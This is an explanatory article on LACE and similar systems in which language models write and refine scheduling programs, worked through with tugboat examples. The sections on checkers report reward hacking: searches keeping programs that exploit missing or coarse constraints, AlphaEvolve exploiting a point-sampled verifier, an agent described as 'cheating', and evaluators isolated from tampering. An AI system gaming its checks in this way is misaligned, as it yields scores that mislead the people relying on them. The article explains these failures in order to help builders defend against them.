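# LACE: an AI system that writes several complementary programs for scheduling problems

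## What LACE does and why scheduling problems need it

LACE is an AI system for scheduling problems, such as deciding which tugboat in a port should help which ship, and when. The news site Techno-Science described it in October 2026. LACE uses language models, which are AI models trained on text and code, to write small programs that each build schedules in a different way. Software tools then check the schedules, for example to make sure that no tugboat has two ships at once, and compare their quality. LACE keeps the programs that do well and improves them over repeated trials. It retains several complementary programs because one may be better when there are very many ships and another when the ships are spread out. For each new case, it picks the program that seems to fit best.

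All of this comes from one Techno-Science news article, which gives no authors, institution or paper title. It also omits which language models LACE uses, what they cost to run, how many programs LACE keeps and how it picks one. (A separate system from August 2026, also called LACE, automates machine learning.) The gaps are frustrating because the reported scores are high, averaging 0.945 on 36 established test problems against 0.870 for the best competing AI system.

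Similar systems suggest what the missing details might be. *EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also produces a small set of complementary programs. It tested up to 2,000 candidates written by the model DeepSeek-V3 and kept ten, and the search took about three hours on one desktop processor. *HeurAgenix* (2025) describes a system that lets a language model, or a smaller model trained for the purpose, choose which program to use. LACE may do something similar, or it may run every program it has kept and take the best schedule.

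A language model can propose a schedule directly or write a program that produces one. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes the two requests. In one, the model receives a single case with all its numbers and returns a solution. In the other, it receives a description of a whole class of problems and returns an algorithm, which then has 30 seconds to solve each case in the class. In *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Algorithm Design*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) noted that models that give solutions directly are hard to interpret and have trouble producing large solutions. A program can also be reused. If a ship arrives two hours late, the port can run the program again without going back to the language model.

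### The terms, with tugboats

Assigning tugs is a problem in combinatorial optimization, which means finding the best arrangement among a finite but usually enormous number of them. *CO-Bench*, by Sun, Feng and colleagues, collects 36 real-world problems of this type as a test for AI agents. *SpecEvo*, by Ha, Zhu and colleagues (2026), uses the same collection for another program-writing system. The 36 problems in the LACE trials are probably these too, although Techno-Science didn't name them.

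An instance is one concrete case of a problem. For the tugs, it might be one day's ships in one port, with the available tugs and the travel times between berths. A constraint is a rule that a schedule must obey. For example, a tug can't be in two places at once, and it can't start its next job before it has had time to get there. A schedule that obeys all the constraints is feasible.

Many feasible schedules are still bad, so the port also needs an objective, a number to minimize or maximize. Total waiting time and fuel use are obvious choices, but a schedule that is best for one may be poor for the other.

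A solver is a program that takes an instance and returns a schedule. A checker is code that tests whether a schedule is feasible and computes its objective. The checker for tugs is fairly simple. It goes through each tug's jobs, adds up the travel and service times, and looks for conflicts. Writing a good solver is much harder. Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, said they tested AI on scheduling because candidate schedules are easy to check but good ones are hard to find. LACE depends on this difference too. Because checking is easy, the system can run a thousand mediocre programs and discard nearly all of them without a person reading any.

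Better schedules can save substantial money. Researchers in Singapore tested a tug-scheduling model on real data from the city's port, and it cut total sail costs by 12.8 percent compared to current practice, according to A*STAR's *Tackling tugboat timing woes*. Speed matters too, because port plans change often. Zhao Weili, who directs an automation center at Qingdao Port in China, told People's Daily Online that planners there used to combine 132 variables by hand to plan berths (*Qingdao Port pushes intelligence deployment*). They revised the plan several times a day, since a change to one ship meant recalculating the entire schedule.

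### Why a computer can't just try everything

Suppose that 20 ships are waiting and the port has to decide the order in which to serve them. Any of the 20 can go first, any of the remaining 19 second, and so on, which gives

20 × 19 × 18 × … × 2 × 1 = 20! = 2,432,902,008,176,640,000

possible orders. Shinkyu Park, an engineering professor at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, gave Arab News the same figure of about 2.4 quintillion for ships competing for berths, and pointed out that it excludes cranes, storage and trucks. A computer that checked a billion orders per second would need about 77 years. With 21 ships it would need 21 times as long, roughly 1,600 years, and with 25 ships nearly 500 million. Faster hardware barely helps, since a machine 20 times as fast can handle about one more ship in the same time.

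Those figures are also for a single queue. If the port has four tugs and each ship needs one of them, a schedule must divide the ships among the tugs and put each tug's ships in order. That makes 1,771 times as many possible schedules, about 4.3 sextillion.

A problem with a huge number of possible arrangements isn't necessarily hard. Twenty names also have 20! possible orders, but a computer can alphabetize them instantly because sorting has a shortcut that avoids checking almost all of them. Tug scheduling has no known shortcut of that kind. Even with one tug and no deadlines, finding the order of jobs with the least travel is a version of the traveling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. This problem is NP-hard. No known method is guaranteed to solve every large instance quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Particular instances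 can still be easy, which leaves room for clever programs.

### Exact methods and heuristics

An exact method can prove that a schedule is the best one without checking all the others. A common approach, branch and bound, splits the possible schedules into groups, such as all those in which a certain tug takes the tanker first. For each group it computes a lower bound, a total wait that no schedule in the group can go below. If the best schedule found so far has a total wait of 300 minutes and a group has a lower bound of 320, the method can discard the whole group, however many schedules it contains. When no groups remain, the best schedule found is optimal. The search can take far too long if the bounds are loose, as they often are on large instances.

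General-purpose solvers accept any problem written in the mathematical form they support, and they typically combine exact search with faster methods. If a solver runs out of time, it returns the best schedule it has found and a bound on how much better any other schedule could be.

Albrecht and colleagues worked on problems where this room matters. In a job shop, each job is a fixed sequence of operations on particular machines, a machine handles one operation at a time, and the objective is to finish everything as early as possible. The length of the longest job gives a simple lower bound, since the schedule can't be shorter than that. For an instance with 100 jobs and 1,000 machines, the best known bound was 522,298 time units, while the best known schedule took 533,080. The researchers gave the problem to an agent, a language model that runs code and uses the results to decide what to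 do next. The agent wrote a solver that found a schedule of 525,515 time units, which is at most about 0.6 percent longer than the best possible schedule.

The agent's solver was a heuristic, a practical procedure that finds good schedules without guaranteeing they are the best. A heuristic may well find the optimal schedule, but it cannot prove on its own that the schedule is optimal. On two related instances, the same solver's schedules exactly matched the lower bound, which proved they were optimal.

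People have been writing heuristics for tugs for some time. *ALNS for Tugboat Scheduling in Inland Waterway* (2025) gives one for tugs that move barges, using a technique called adaptive large neighborhood search. The program first builds a schedule by simple insertion of orders. It then repeats one step many times: it takes some orders out of the schedule, puts them back differently, and compares the result with what it had before. A better schedule always replaces the current one. A worse schedule sometimes does too, with probability

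e^(−d/T),

where d is the amount by which the new schedule is worse and T is a "temperature" that the program adjusts as it runs. If d is 5, the probability is about 61 percent when T is 10 and less than 1 percent when T is 1. It may seem odd to accept worse schedules on purpose. But a search that only ever accepts improvements can get stuck at a schedule that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists elsewhere. The program also has several ways of removing and reinserting orders, and it adjusts how often it uses each one according to past results.

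### Why a good rule in one port can be a bad one in another

Every heuristic relies on some assumption about what instances look like. The rule "send the tug to the nearest waiting ship" is sensible in a compact harbor, where it keeps travel short. But it does badly when one ship is waiting 10 minutes east of the tug and ten ships are waiting together at an anchorage 11 minutes west. The rule sends the tug east first because that trip is one minute shorter. Counting only travel time, the ten ships then wait 31 minutes each, and the total wait is 320 minutes. Going west first would reduce the total to 142 minutes, less than half as much.

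More sophisticated rules have this problem too. In the EoH-S work, Liu and colleagues compared heuristics for online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and a program must fit them into as few bins as possible. One heuristic came from EoH, an earlier language-model system, and another was Best Fit, a traditional rule. With 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200, the EoH heuristic used 0.4 percent more bins than the theoretical minimum, and Best Fit used 1.6 percent more. With 200 to 500 items and bins of capacity 100, Best Fit did better, at 6.3 percent above the minimum compared with 12.2 percent for the EoH heuristic. Bin capacity seems to explain more of this reversal than the number of items, since the EoH heuristic also clearly lost with 1,000 to 2,000 items when the capacity was 100. Someone who had tested only on the larger bins would have picked the wrong program for the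 smaller ones.

*MOSAIC* (2026), which presents another system for generating heuristics, makes the general claim that no single heuristic dominates across different kinds of instance. Most earlier systems nonetheless looked for the one program with the best average score on a set of training instances. A search that selects by average score tends to discard a program that is excellent on a few unusual instances but mediocre on the rest.

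LACE addresses this with a portfolio, a small set of programs that each do well where the others do badly, and a selector, which decides which program to use on a given instance. In the bin-packing tests, the set of ten heuristics from EoH-S did better than both Best Fit and the EoH heuristic in the two settings above, at 0.3 and 5.2 percent. This is decent evidence for the idea, though bin packing is a simpler problem than running a port.

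### What builders and judges have to do

*LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* divides work on a real operations problem into formulation, algorithm design, implementation, validation and deployment. The builders of a system like LACE start by writing down the constraints and the objective and turning them into a checker. They then need instances on which the language models can try out their programs, and separate ones for the final test. In *AutoSECO*, for example, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let their agents practice on synthetic instances and withheld the public benchmarks until the solvers were complete. The builders then have to decide which programs to keep and how the selector will choose among them, compare the results with strong existing methods, and find out whether the schedules work for the people who run the tugs. Anyone judging the system should go through the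 same steps, and should probably be most suspicious of the checker. If one model writes both the program and its checks, a constraint it has misread can be missing from both, and an infeasible schedule will pass. *VERAS* (2026) describes a system that addresses this with a separate verification agent. It passed 42.99 percent of the tasks in ORAgentBench, a test of operations problems, compared with 35.51 percent for the coding agent Codex using the same language model.

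## Stating the tugboat problem so that a program can be checked

Checking a program requires exact rules, and a description in plain English is too imprecise. Techno-Science mentions only that each tug in LACE's problem has its own availability, that trips take time and that the port has to respect certain schedules. Published tug studies express the data, decisions and constraints as formulas in a mathematical model. A simple model looks like this.

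Each ship i has a ready time r_i, a service time p_i, a required number of tugs n_i and a minimum power m_i for those tugs. Each tug k has a power P_k and a starting position, from which it needs a_ki minutes to reach ship i. After finishing with ship i, a tug needs t_ij minutes to reach ship j.

A schedule has to settle which tugs help which ship, and when. Let x_ki equal 1 if tug k helps ship i and 0 if it doesn't, and let s_i be the minute when the service for ship i starts. A feasible schedule obeys five constraints:

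- Σ_k x_ki = n_i. Ship i gets exactly the number of tugs it needs.
- P_k ≥ m_i if x_ki = 1. Every tug that helps ship i is strong enough.
- s_i ≥ r_i. Service doesn't start before the ship is ready.
- s_i ≥ a_ki if x_ki = 1. Service doesn't start before the tug could have arrived from its starting position.
- s_j ≥ s_i + p_i + t_ij or s_i ≥ s_j + p_j + t_ji, if x_ki = x_kj = 1. A tug that helps two ships finishes with one and travels to the other before it starts again.

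The last one is the no-overlap constraint, and it causes most of the difficulty because of the "or". Many general-purpose solvers accept only linear formulas, which have no "or". Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-objective fuzzy programming model for port tugboat scheduling*, used a standard trick to get around this. They introduced a variable, here called y_kij, that equals 1 if tug k goes straight from ship i to ship j and 0 otherwise. The constraint then becomes

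s_j ≥ s_i + p_i + t_ij − M(1 − y_kij),

where M is a very large number. If y_kij is 1, the last term disappears and the tug must have time to get there. If y_kij is 0, the right-hand side is far below zero and the constraint has no effect. A checker doesn't need the trick, since it can read the order of the jobs from the schedule.

Real ports have more complicated rules. In Guangzhou, for example, a ship between 270 and 390 meters long normally needs three tugs, at least two of them with 4,000 horsepower or more. Ren and colleagues also accept a group of tugs whose combined power is high enough, so a checker that tested each tug separately would reject some schedules that the port allows.

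The objective here is total waiting time, the sum of s_i − r_i over all ships.

### One tug and two ships

Suppose a port has one tug and two ships, and both ships are ready at minute 0. Ship A needs 20 minutes of service and ship B needs 40. In a spread-out port, the tug is 30 minutes from A and 5 minutes from B, and the ships are 30 minutes apart.

Under the rule "shortest job first", the tug goes to A first. It serves A from minute 30 to minute 50 and reaches B at minute 80, so the total wait is 30 + 80 = 110 minutes. Under "nearest ship first", the tug serves B from minute 5 to minute 45 and reaches A at minute 75, so the total wait is 5 + 75 = 80 minutes.

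In a compact port, the same two ships are 5 minutes apart, and the tug starts 5 minutes from A and 4 from B. Shortest job first starts A at minute 5 and B at minute 30, for a total of 35. Nearest ship first starts B at minute 4 and A at minute 49, for a total of 53. Shortest job first is therefore the better rule here, although it was the worse one in the other port with the same ships and service times.

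With only two ships, we can work out exactly why. The first ship waits a minutes while the tug travels to it. The second waits a + p + t minutes, where p is the time the tug takes to serve the first ship and t is the travel time between the two. The total wait is 2a + p + t. Since t is the same in either order, the tug should start with the ship that has the smaller value of 2a + p. In the spread-out port this is 80 for A and 50 for B, and in the compact port it is 30 for A and 48 for B. The nearest-ship-first rule uses only a, and the shortest-job-first rule uses only p.

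This formula doesn't extend to 20 ships and several tugs. For the two ports here, a portfolio of both simple rules would be enough.

The best order also depends on the objective. These are the results for the two ports, in minutes:

| Objective | Spread-out, A first | Spread-out, B first | Compact, A first | Compact, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total waiting | 110 | 80 | 35 | 53 |
| Longest wait | 80 | 75 | 30 | 49 |
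| Completion of the last job | 120 | 95 | 70 | 69 |
| Time spent sailing | 60 | 35 | 10 | 9 |

In the spread-out port, serving B first is better by every measure. In the compact port, serving A first leads to much less waiting, but serving B first finishes one minute earlier and saves one minute of sailing. A program that minimized fuel would correctly choose B first there.

### What tug studies minimize

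Researchers have not agreed on an objective. *An improved gray wolf optimization to solve the multi-objective tugboat scheduling problem* (Yao, Duan and Tang, 2024) lists eight earlier tug studies. Three minimized the longest operating time of any tug, and two minimized total cost. One minimized the longest wait of any ship, one combined delays and costs with the number of ships left unserved, and one combined completion time with fuel.

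A more recent study, *Joint optimization of vessel scheduling and tugboat allocation in seaports* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), uses total waiting time as the objective. Its data came from a port in northern China with a one-way channel, so the program had to schedule ships through the channel as well as assign tugs. The program's schedules had 28.31 percent less waiting on average than first come, first served. That is a large improvement, but first come, first served is a weak baseline because it ignores travel and service times.

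Ren and colleagues show how much the objectives can conflict. They optimized each objective separately in a case based on Guangzhou, with 15 tugs, 25 jobs and six tug bases. The schedule that used the least fuel burned 92,264 kilograms and finished at minute 1,125, while the schedule that finished earliest burned 397,635 kilograms and finished at minute 1,095.

If the objective counts only the finishing time, all schedules that end at minute 1,095 are equally good, and the solver may return a very wasteful one. When the researchers also included fuel in the objective, they found a schedule that ended at minute 1,095 but burned only 145,979 kilograms, so finishing half an hour earlier does not require four times as much fuel. Even a small weight on fuel can help, because it breaks ties between schedules that finish at the same time.

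The study also tested a heuristic loosely based on the flight of seagulls on 45 randomly generated instances, with fuel as the only objective. It matched the optimal values from CPLEX, a commercial general-purpose solver, on the first 21. On the ten largest, CPLEX found no feasible schedule within 10,000 seconds, while the heuristic took 12 to 14 minutes. But from instance 6 to instance 16, the reported optimal fuel use rises by exactly 3,499.05 with each instance, and CPLEX's running time rises by about 8.9 seconds. Random instances shouldn't produce such regular increases, and the paper doesn't explain them. The comparison deserves little weight until someone reproduces it.

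Yao and colleagues chose three objectives: the running time of the tugs, their fuel cost, and surplus power, which is the power of the assigned tugs beyond what the jobs require. The third discourages a port from sending its strongest tug to a small ship. Their heuristic, which is modeled on wolves, matched CPLEX on six small instances and came within 0.9 percent on six more. CPLEX ran out of memory on another three. On ten larger instances, the heuristic's best schedules were 2 to 13 percent better than the average of four other heuristics. The margin over the best competitor was sometimes very small, such as 0.2 percent on the first instance.

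The program then scheduled one day's traffic at Huanghua Port in China, where 21 ships arrived on May 1, 2022. It grouped the ships into eight jobs and assigned tugs to each. The paper doesn't compare this schedule with what the port did that day, so we don't know whether it saved anything, or how much. The paper also reports a single score without giving weights for time, money and power, so it's unclear what the program was trading off. Setting the cost of assisting ships to zero lowered the score by 24 percent, and doing the same for empty sailing lowered it by 2 percent. Most of the score therefore seems to come from running time and surplus power.

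The Singapore model that cut sail costs by 12.8 percent has two objectives, fuel cost and punctuality. Wei, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-objective dynamic tugboat scheduling with speed optimization*, designed it for a port where not all of the day's jobs are known in the morning. According to A*STAR, a request may come only a few hours before the ship needs the tug. The method first builds a schedule for the known requests. As new ones come in, it assigns tugs to them and decides where idle tugs should wait, after simulating what might happen next. It can also change the tugs' speeds, since slower sailing saves fuel but may make a tug late.

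This study is the most convincing for a port manager because it uses the tug company's own scheduling practice as the comparison. It also shows how much the simple model leaves out. With r_i, p_i and t_ij fixed in advance, a checker can determine whether a schedule is feasible for those values, but not whether it will still work when a ship finishes unloading an hour late. Ren and colleagues allow for some of this uncertainty by giving each service time as a range. In their Guangzhou case, the most common range is 15 to 25 minutes, with 18 to 20 the most plausible.

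### A checker, step by step

A checker for the simple model takes an instance and a schedule, which lists the tugs and the start time for each ship. It can work as follows:

1. Confirm that every ship appears exactly once, with the right number of different tugs, and that each of these tugs exists and has enough power.
2. Confirm that no service starts before the ship's ready time.
3. Sort each tug's jobs by start time, and place the tug at its starting position at minute 0.
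4. For each job in turn, add the travel time to the minute when the tug was last free. If the result is later than the job's start time, reject the schedule. Otherwise, move the tug to the ship and set its next free minute to the start time plus the service time.
5. If every tug passes, compute the objective from the start times.

Suppose a program returns a schedule for the spread-out port in which A starts at minute 30 and B at minute 60. Both ships appear, each has its tug, and neither starts before minute 0. The tug reaches A at minute 30, just in time, and is free at minute 50. It then needs 30 minutes to reach B, so it can't be there before minute 80. Because the schedule starts B at minute 60, the checker must reject it.

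This error is easy to miss because the tug never serves both ships at once. The services run from minute 30 to 50 and from minute 60 to 100. Techno-Science's only example of a LACE check is a test for overlapping services, and a checker that ran only that test would accept this schedule. LACE's checker probably accounts for travel, since the article says that trips take time.

In step 5, the checker should compute the total wait itself and ignore any score the program reports, because a program that gets the start times wrong may also get the score wrong.

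Builders can prevent some errors by having the program return only the order of each tug's jobs. Trusted code then works out the earliest possible start times, allowing enough time for each tug to travel. The heuristic from Ren and colleagues works roughly like this. This approach needs further checks, because two tugs with separate job lists may arrive at a shared ship at different times.

### How the statement goes wrong

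If the builders forget a constraint, the search for better programs will tend to find programs that exploit the gap. Suppose the checker for the spread-out port includes the trip to the first ship but omits the trip between ships. A program can then start B at minute 5 and A at minute 45, for a total wait of 50 minutes, although the best schedule a tug can carry out has a total of 80. A system that keeps the programs with the best scores will therefore keep this one over a program that produces workable schedules. The Singapore researchers complained of a similar omission in earlier tug models, which they said generally ignored the time a tug takes to move to another location.

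Omitting step 1 is even worse. A checker that adds up the waits of only the ships listed would give an empty schedule a perfect score, because its total waiting time would be zero.

Something similar happened in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), which studied a different problem. A language model stores intermediate results as it reads a text, and the programs had to choose which of these to keep within a fixed limit. Two of four runs initially produced programs that scored 95.6, the same as keeping everything, because they did keep everything. The line of code that should have cut the list to the permitted length was missing its last few characters, and the evaluator did not count the entries. The researchers added the count, repaired the programs and ran the test again.

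A checker can also include the right constraint but test it too coarsely. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports this problem in AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs with language models. Some mathematical conditions had to hold everywhere, but the verifier tested them only at separate points, and AlphaEvolve found solutions that exploited the gaps. Similarly, a tug checker that checked each tug's position only every ten minutes could miss a five-minute overlap.

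Too many constraints are also a problem, though a less dangerous one. Yao and colleagues require a tug to return to a base after every job. If the tug in the two-ship example starts at its base and must return there between ships, the lowest possible total wait rises from 80 to 85 minutes in the spread-out port and from 35 to 39 in the compact one. Those schedules are safe to use, but the rule excludes better ones, so even the best program can't find them.

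Some systems add a penalty to the score of an infeasible schedule instead of rejecting it. This can help a search, because a schedule that is five minutes short of travel time is more useful than one that is five hours short. But the penalty has to be large enough. With a penalty of half a point for each missing minute, the schedule that starts B at 5 and A at 45 would score 50 + 15 = 65, better than any feasible schedule. Ren and colleagues set their penalty for conflicting jobs at a million points per minute, which no saving in fuel could offset, since the fuel totals in their tests were between about 56,000 and 137,000.

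The weights in an objective need the same care. In the compact port, suppose the score is the total wait plus c points for each minute of sailing. Serving A first scores 35 + 10c and serving B first scores 53 + 9c, so serving B first is better whenever c is more than 18. A port that set c to 20 would accept 18 more minutes of waiting to save one minute of sailing. Fuel may be expensive enough to justify that, but the port should make that decision deliberately. The penalty for leaving a ship unserved needs the same care. If it adds 60 points per ship in the spread-out port, the best schedule serves B and leaves out A, for a score of 5 + 60 = 65.

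Ren and colleagues ran into a real case of this. Ship departure times are hard to predict because loading and unloading times vary, so they wanted tugs to have time to spare before each uncertain departure. One of their three objectives was to maximize this buffer time, summed over all the tugs assigned to the ship. One ship needed two tugs, but the schedule that scored best on this objective sent it every tug with enough power, because each extra tug added its own buffer to the sum. Total fuel use was six times the minimum. The constraints allowed this because they set a minimum number of tugs per ship but no maximum. The researchers conceded that the result was somewhat irrational, but argued that it could be reasonable to keep tugs free for an uncertain departure. This argument is hard to accept, since even their compromise between all three objectives sent ten tugs to the same ship. Counting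 the buffer once per ship, or requiring exactly two tugs, would have removed the incentive to send extra tugs.

Their weights seem to contain a mistake too. The researchers rescaled each objective so that its best value counted as 1, and gave weights of 0.5 to fuel, 0.2 to buffer time and 0.3 to completion time. These weights add up to 1, so no schedule should score above 1, yet one has a reported score of 1.0254. With the listed weights, it would score 0.825. Changing the completion time weight to 0.5 gives exactly the reported score, so the code may have used the first weight twice. This probably made little difference here because almost all the schedules finished at the same minute, but it could have changed which schedule scored best if finishing times had varied more.

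An unusual schedule is often the first sign that the problem statement is missing a constraint. In one of the simulated cases from Yao and colleagues, with 20 jobs and 32 tugs, the best schedule used tug 1 repeatedly and left tugs 3 to 8 idle. They attributed this to the power of the tugs and the needs of the jobs, and suggested adding a constraint on continuous work.

Builders usually need several rounds of this. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes an agent that checked each experiment for known loopholes before the experiment started. The agent caught many, but others appeared during the runs. One user recalled that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Users often ran a short exploratory experiment, looked at what it produced, and restarted with a corrected objective.

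Tug builders could do the same, and they could also test the checker before any language model writes a program. For example, they could write schedules by hand that each break a single constraint, and confirm that the checker rejects them all. The schedule that starts A at 30 and B at 60 would be a good test. Such tests cover only the rules that someone has written down, and the engineering professor Shinkyu Park told Arab News that experienced port staff rarely write down their safety criteria.

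## Having language models write and improve the programs

Once a port has a working checker, a language model can write a scheduling program, see how it did and try again. LACE works this way too. Techno-Science doesn't give the steps, but most published systems follow roughly the same loop:

1. Build a prompt from the problem statement, the input and output formats, and a few earlier programs with their scores.
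2. Ask a language model for a new program, often with a sentence or two about the idea behind it.
3. Run the program on a set of development instances, with a time limit for each.
4. Pass each schedule to the checker, which rejects it or computes its objective. Combine the results into a score.
5. Store the program with its score, its running time and any error messages.
6. Choose which stored programs and results the model will see next, and go back to step 1.
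7. Stop when the budget of programs, hours or dollars runs out, or when the best score hasn't improved for a set number of rounds. Return the best program.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleEvol*, write the goal as finding the program h with the highest value of

g(h) = the average of −f(h(x)) over the development instances x,

where h(x) is the schedule that the program returns for instance x, and f is the objective to minimize. The minus sign makes higher scores better. The formula covers only the development instances, so a program can have an excellent score and still do badly in a port that isn't among them.

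### Two rounds with one tug

The two rounds below are invented for illustration. The development instances are the two-ship ports from the previous section, and the score is the average total wait, so lower is better.

In round 1, the model writes a program for "nearest ship first" but leaves out the tug's trip between the ships. In the spread-out port, the program starts ship B at minute 5 and ship A at minute 45. The checker rejects this schedule because the tug can't reach A before minute 75. The loop sends the error back to the model, which adds the missing trip. With the repaired program, the total wait is 80 minutes in the spread-out port and 53 in the compact one, an average of 66.5.

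In round 2, the prompt includes this program, its results, and a note that ship A waited 49 minutes in the compact port, mostly because the tug was busy with B. The model changes the rule to "start with the ship that has the smallest sum of travel time and service time". In the spread-out port the sums are 50 for A and 45 for B, so the tug still starts with B. In the compact port they are 25 and 44, so the tug now starts with A. The total waits are 80 and 35, and the average falls to 57.5, the lowest possible for these two ports.

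The new rule is still wrong in general. With two ships, the tug should compare them by 2a + p, where a is the travel time and p is the service time, but the model wrote a + p. Both rules give the same schedules in these two ports, so the mistake doesn't affect the score.

### Where the loop came from

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, established this approach. A person writes most of the program and the language model writes one part. FunSearch divides its programs into separate groups, or islands, so that one early success doesn't take over the search. It found new constructions in extremal combinatorics, a branch of mathematics that studies how large a collection can get before some pattern has to appear in it.

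Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), from 2024, is the system whose bin-packing heuristic did worse than Best Fit on the smaller bins. It stores each heuristic as both code and a description in ordinary language, and revises the two together. It prompts the language model to do one of four things: write a program very different from the given ones, write one that shares their main idea, modify a given program, or change a given program's parameters.

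Later systems mostly changed what the model sees and how the search chooses what to show it. ReEvo adds written reflections on earlier results, MCTS-AHD arranges the programs in a tree, and AlphaEvolve applies the loop to a wide range of mathematical and engineering problems. Some newer systems adjust the search while it runs, and a few retrain the language model on each problem. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most of these systems, people still design the search and the model only proposes the next program.

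### A schedule or a program

A language model could make each scheduling decision itself instead of writing programs to do so. *DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) tested this in a simulated workshop where jobs arrive over time and machines break down. At each decision point, the model chose an operation and a machine for it. The study compared ten models with 24 fixed rules on 70 instances, and measured how much longer each schedule was than the best one observed for that instance.

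The models' schedules were 1.01 to 1.93 percent longer on average, compared with 1.11 percent for the best fixed rule, 1.94 percent for the median rule and 51.52 percent for the worst. The models reliably avoided terrible decisions, but even the best model was statistically indistinguishable from a simple rule that needs almost no computation. In a related test, the setup that used the fewest tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, used about 3.8 million.

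Giving the model more information sometimes seemed to make the schedules worse. Schedules were on average 0.65 percent longer than the best when the model was given summary statistics, and 1.66 percent longer when it was also given detailed structural information. Cao and colleagues call this an "observability paradox", but the evidence for it is weak because the 1.66 percent figure has a standard error of about one percentage point. The medians are much closer, at 0.25 and 0.35 percent, so a few very bad schedules probably explain most of the difference.

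The models in that study were mostly small or cheap, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and current frontier models would probably do better. But programs have an advantage even with a strong model. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Jackie Baek of New York University asked GPT-5.6 Sol for both a reusable inventory algorithm and separate policies for individual problems. One query for the algorithm took 10 minutes and covered all 19 instances of a problem class. The separate queries took an average of 37 minutes each, or almost 12 hours in total. The reusable algorithm cut costs by 1.27 percent relative to the best earlier methods, and the individual policies cut them by 1.32 percent. That is a small gain for so much extra time, especially for a port that has to revise its schedule several times a day.

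### One rule or a whole solver

The model can write only part of the program. In *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (2026), the model writes one decision rule inside a fixed procedure. For the traveling salesman problem, the rule takes the current city, the starting city, the unvisited cities and the distances, and returns the next city. For a job shop, the rule picks the next operation from those that are ready.

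A tug version would have fixed code that keeps the clock, moves the tugs and calls the model's rule whenever a tug becomes free. The fixed code can enforce the travel times, which would have prevented the illustration's error of leaving out the trip between ships. But the procedure around the rule limits how good the results can be. In the SimpleEvol tests, the best rule written with GPT-5-mini produced tours 4.77 percent longer than near-optimal ones with 50 cities, and 9.49 percent longer with 200. Much of this gap is likely due to the procedure, which adds one city at a time and never revises a choice.

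*G-LNS* (2026) describes an intermediate option that uses large neighborhood search, as the program for barges does. The language model writes both the code that removes parts of a solution and the code that reinserts them. The system scores the two kinds of code in pairs, because a good removal is of little use if the reinsertion is bad.

A model that writes a whole solver can combine methods, which it can't do when it writes only a single scoring rule. Baek found that GPT-5.6 Sol's programs for choosing which products to offer solved small cases exactly. For larger cases, the programs generated several quick starting solutions and used local improvements.

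In *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces*, Li and Li (2026) had language models rewrite the rules for production lines and automated vehicles in a simulated factory. The best policy from a language model scored 78.61 out of 100, while the best competing method scored in the low 60s. The competing methods included 135 combinations of standard rules and a mathematical model that was re-solved as new tasks appeared. But only the language model could decide when vehicles charged their batteries, which Li and Li acknowledge explains part of the gap. This is a reason for builders to let the model write more of the program, as long as the checker can catch the additional mistakes.

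### A fixed search or an agent

SimpleEvol asks the model for one new program at a time, without islands or separate kinds of request. It shows the model its recent attempts, with their scores, running times and errors. At regular intervals, the model condenses the older history into short notes, and the best program so far stays in the prompt.

Zhu and colleagues compared SimpleEvol with FunSearch, EoH and ReEvo, using ten language models and up to 820 programs per run. They tested the methods on two routing problems and on flow-shop scheduling, in which every job visits the machines in the same order. On the traveling salesman problem with 50 cities and GPT-5-mini, SimpleEvol's tours were 4.77 percent longer than the reference, compared with 5.50 percent for FunSearch, 6.76 for EoH and 7.98 for ReEvo. On a standard set of flow-shop instances, SimpleEvol did best of the four methods with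 eight of the ten models. The traveling salesman experiments cost about $1,272, roughly $11 per run.

The researchers also argue that simpler systems gain more from stronger models. They plotted performance against model ability, and SimpleEvol had the steepest line. But they defined performance as 1 divided by the gap to the reference, so the same improvement counts for more when a program is already good. Cutting the gap from 5 to 4 percent raises this measure by 5 points, while cutting it from 10 to 9 percent raises it by only 1.1. The direct comparisons are more convincing than the slopes, and some are very close. On the largest vehicle routing problems, SimpleEvol's gap was 4.26 percent and EoH's was 4.28 percent.

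AgentDiscover gives a coding agent more control. The agent chooses which earlier programs to read, runs its own experiments, and decides when to submit a program for scoring. A database stores every attempt. The evaluator runs on a separate server, so the agent can't tamper with it. When the agent stalls, it records what it learned and stops, and a new agent starts with the same database but without the old conversation.

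Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested this on five past optimization contests from AtCoder, a programming site. All the systems used Claude Opus 5, and within each contest they had the same budget, between $120 and $200. AgentDiscover's programs would have placed first in all five contests, while those of OpenEvolve, an open-source system with a fixed evolutionary search, would have placed between 1st and 37th. CORAL, another system in which agents direct the search, also beat OpenEvolve in every contest. By that measure it did better than EvoX, which adapts its search within limits set by its designers.

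But letting an agent direct the search isn't always enough. In a task to speed up a small program on a simulated processor, AgentDiscover cut the program to 960 cycles for $100, while EvoX reached 1,098 and CORAL only 1,148. AgentDiscover's design probably matters too, especially the way it starts fresh after a stall. Each result comes from a single run, so the close ones could easily change with a second.

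Farahbakhsh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which Gupta and colleagues compared 30 fixed search strategies with equal budgets and found that none reliably beat a simple baseline across models and problems. This makes it hard to justify an elaborate fixed search for tugs unless someone has tested it against a simple one.

### A score or an account of what went wrong

A model that sees only a total wait of 320 minutes can tell that a program is bad but not why. To give their agents more information, Li and Li ran each factory policy ten times with different random events, then replayed the worst run and stored its events in a database. A manager agent searched this database for bottlenecks and proposed several changes, and editing agents wrote a new policy for each change. The best new policy replaced the old one only if its average score was higher.

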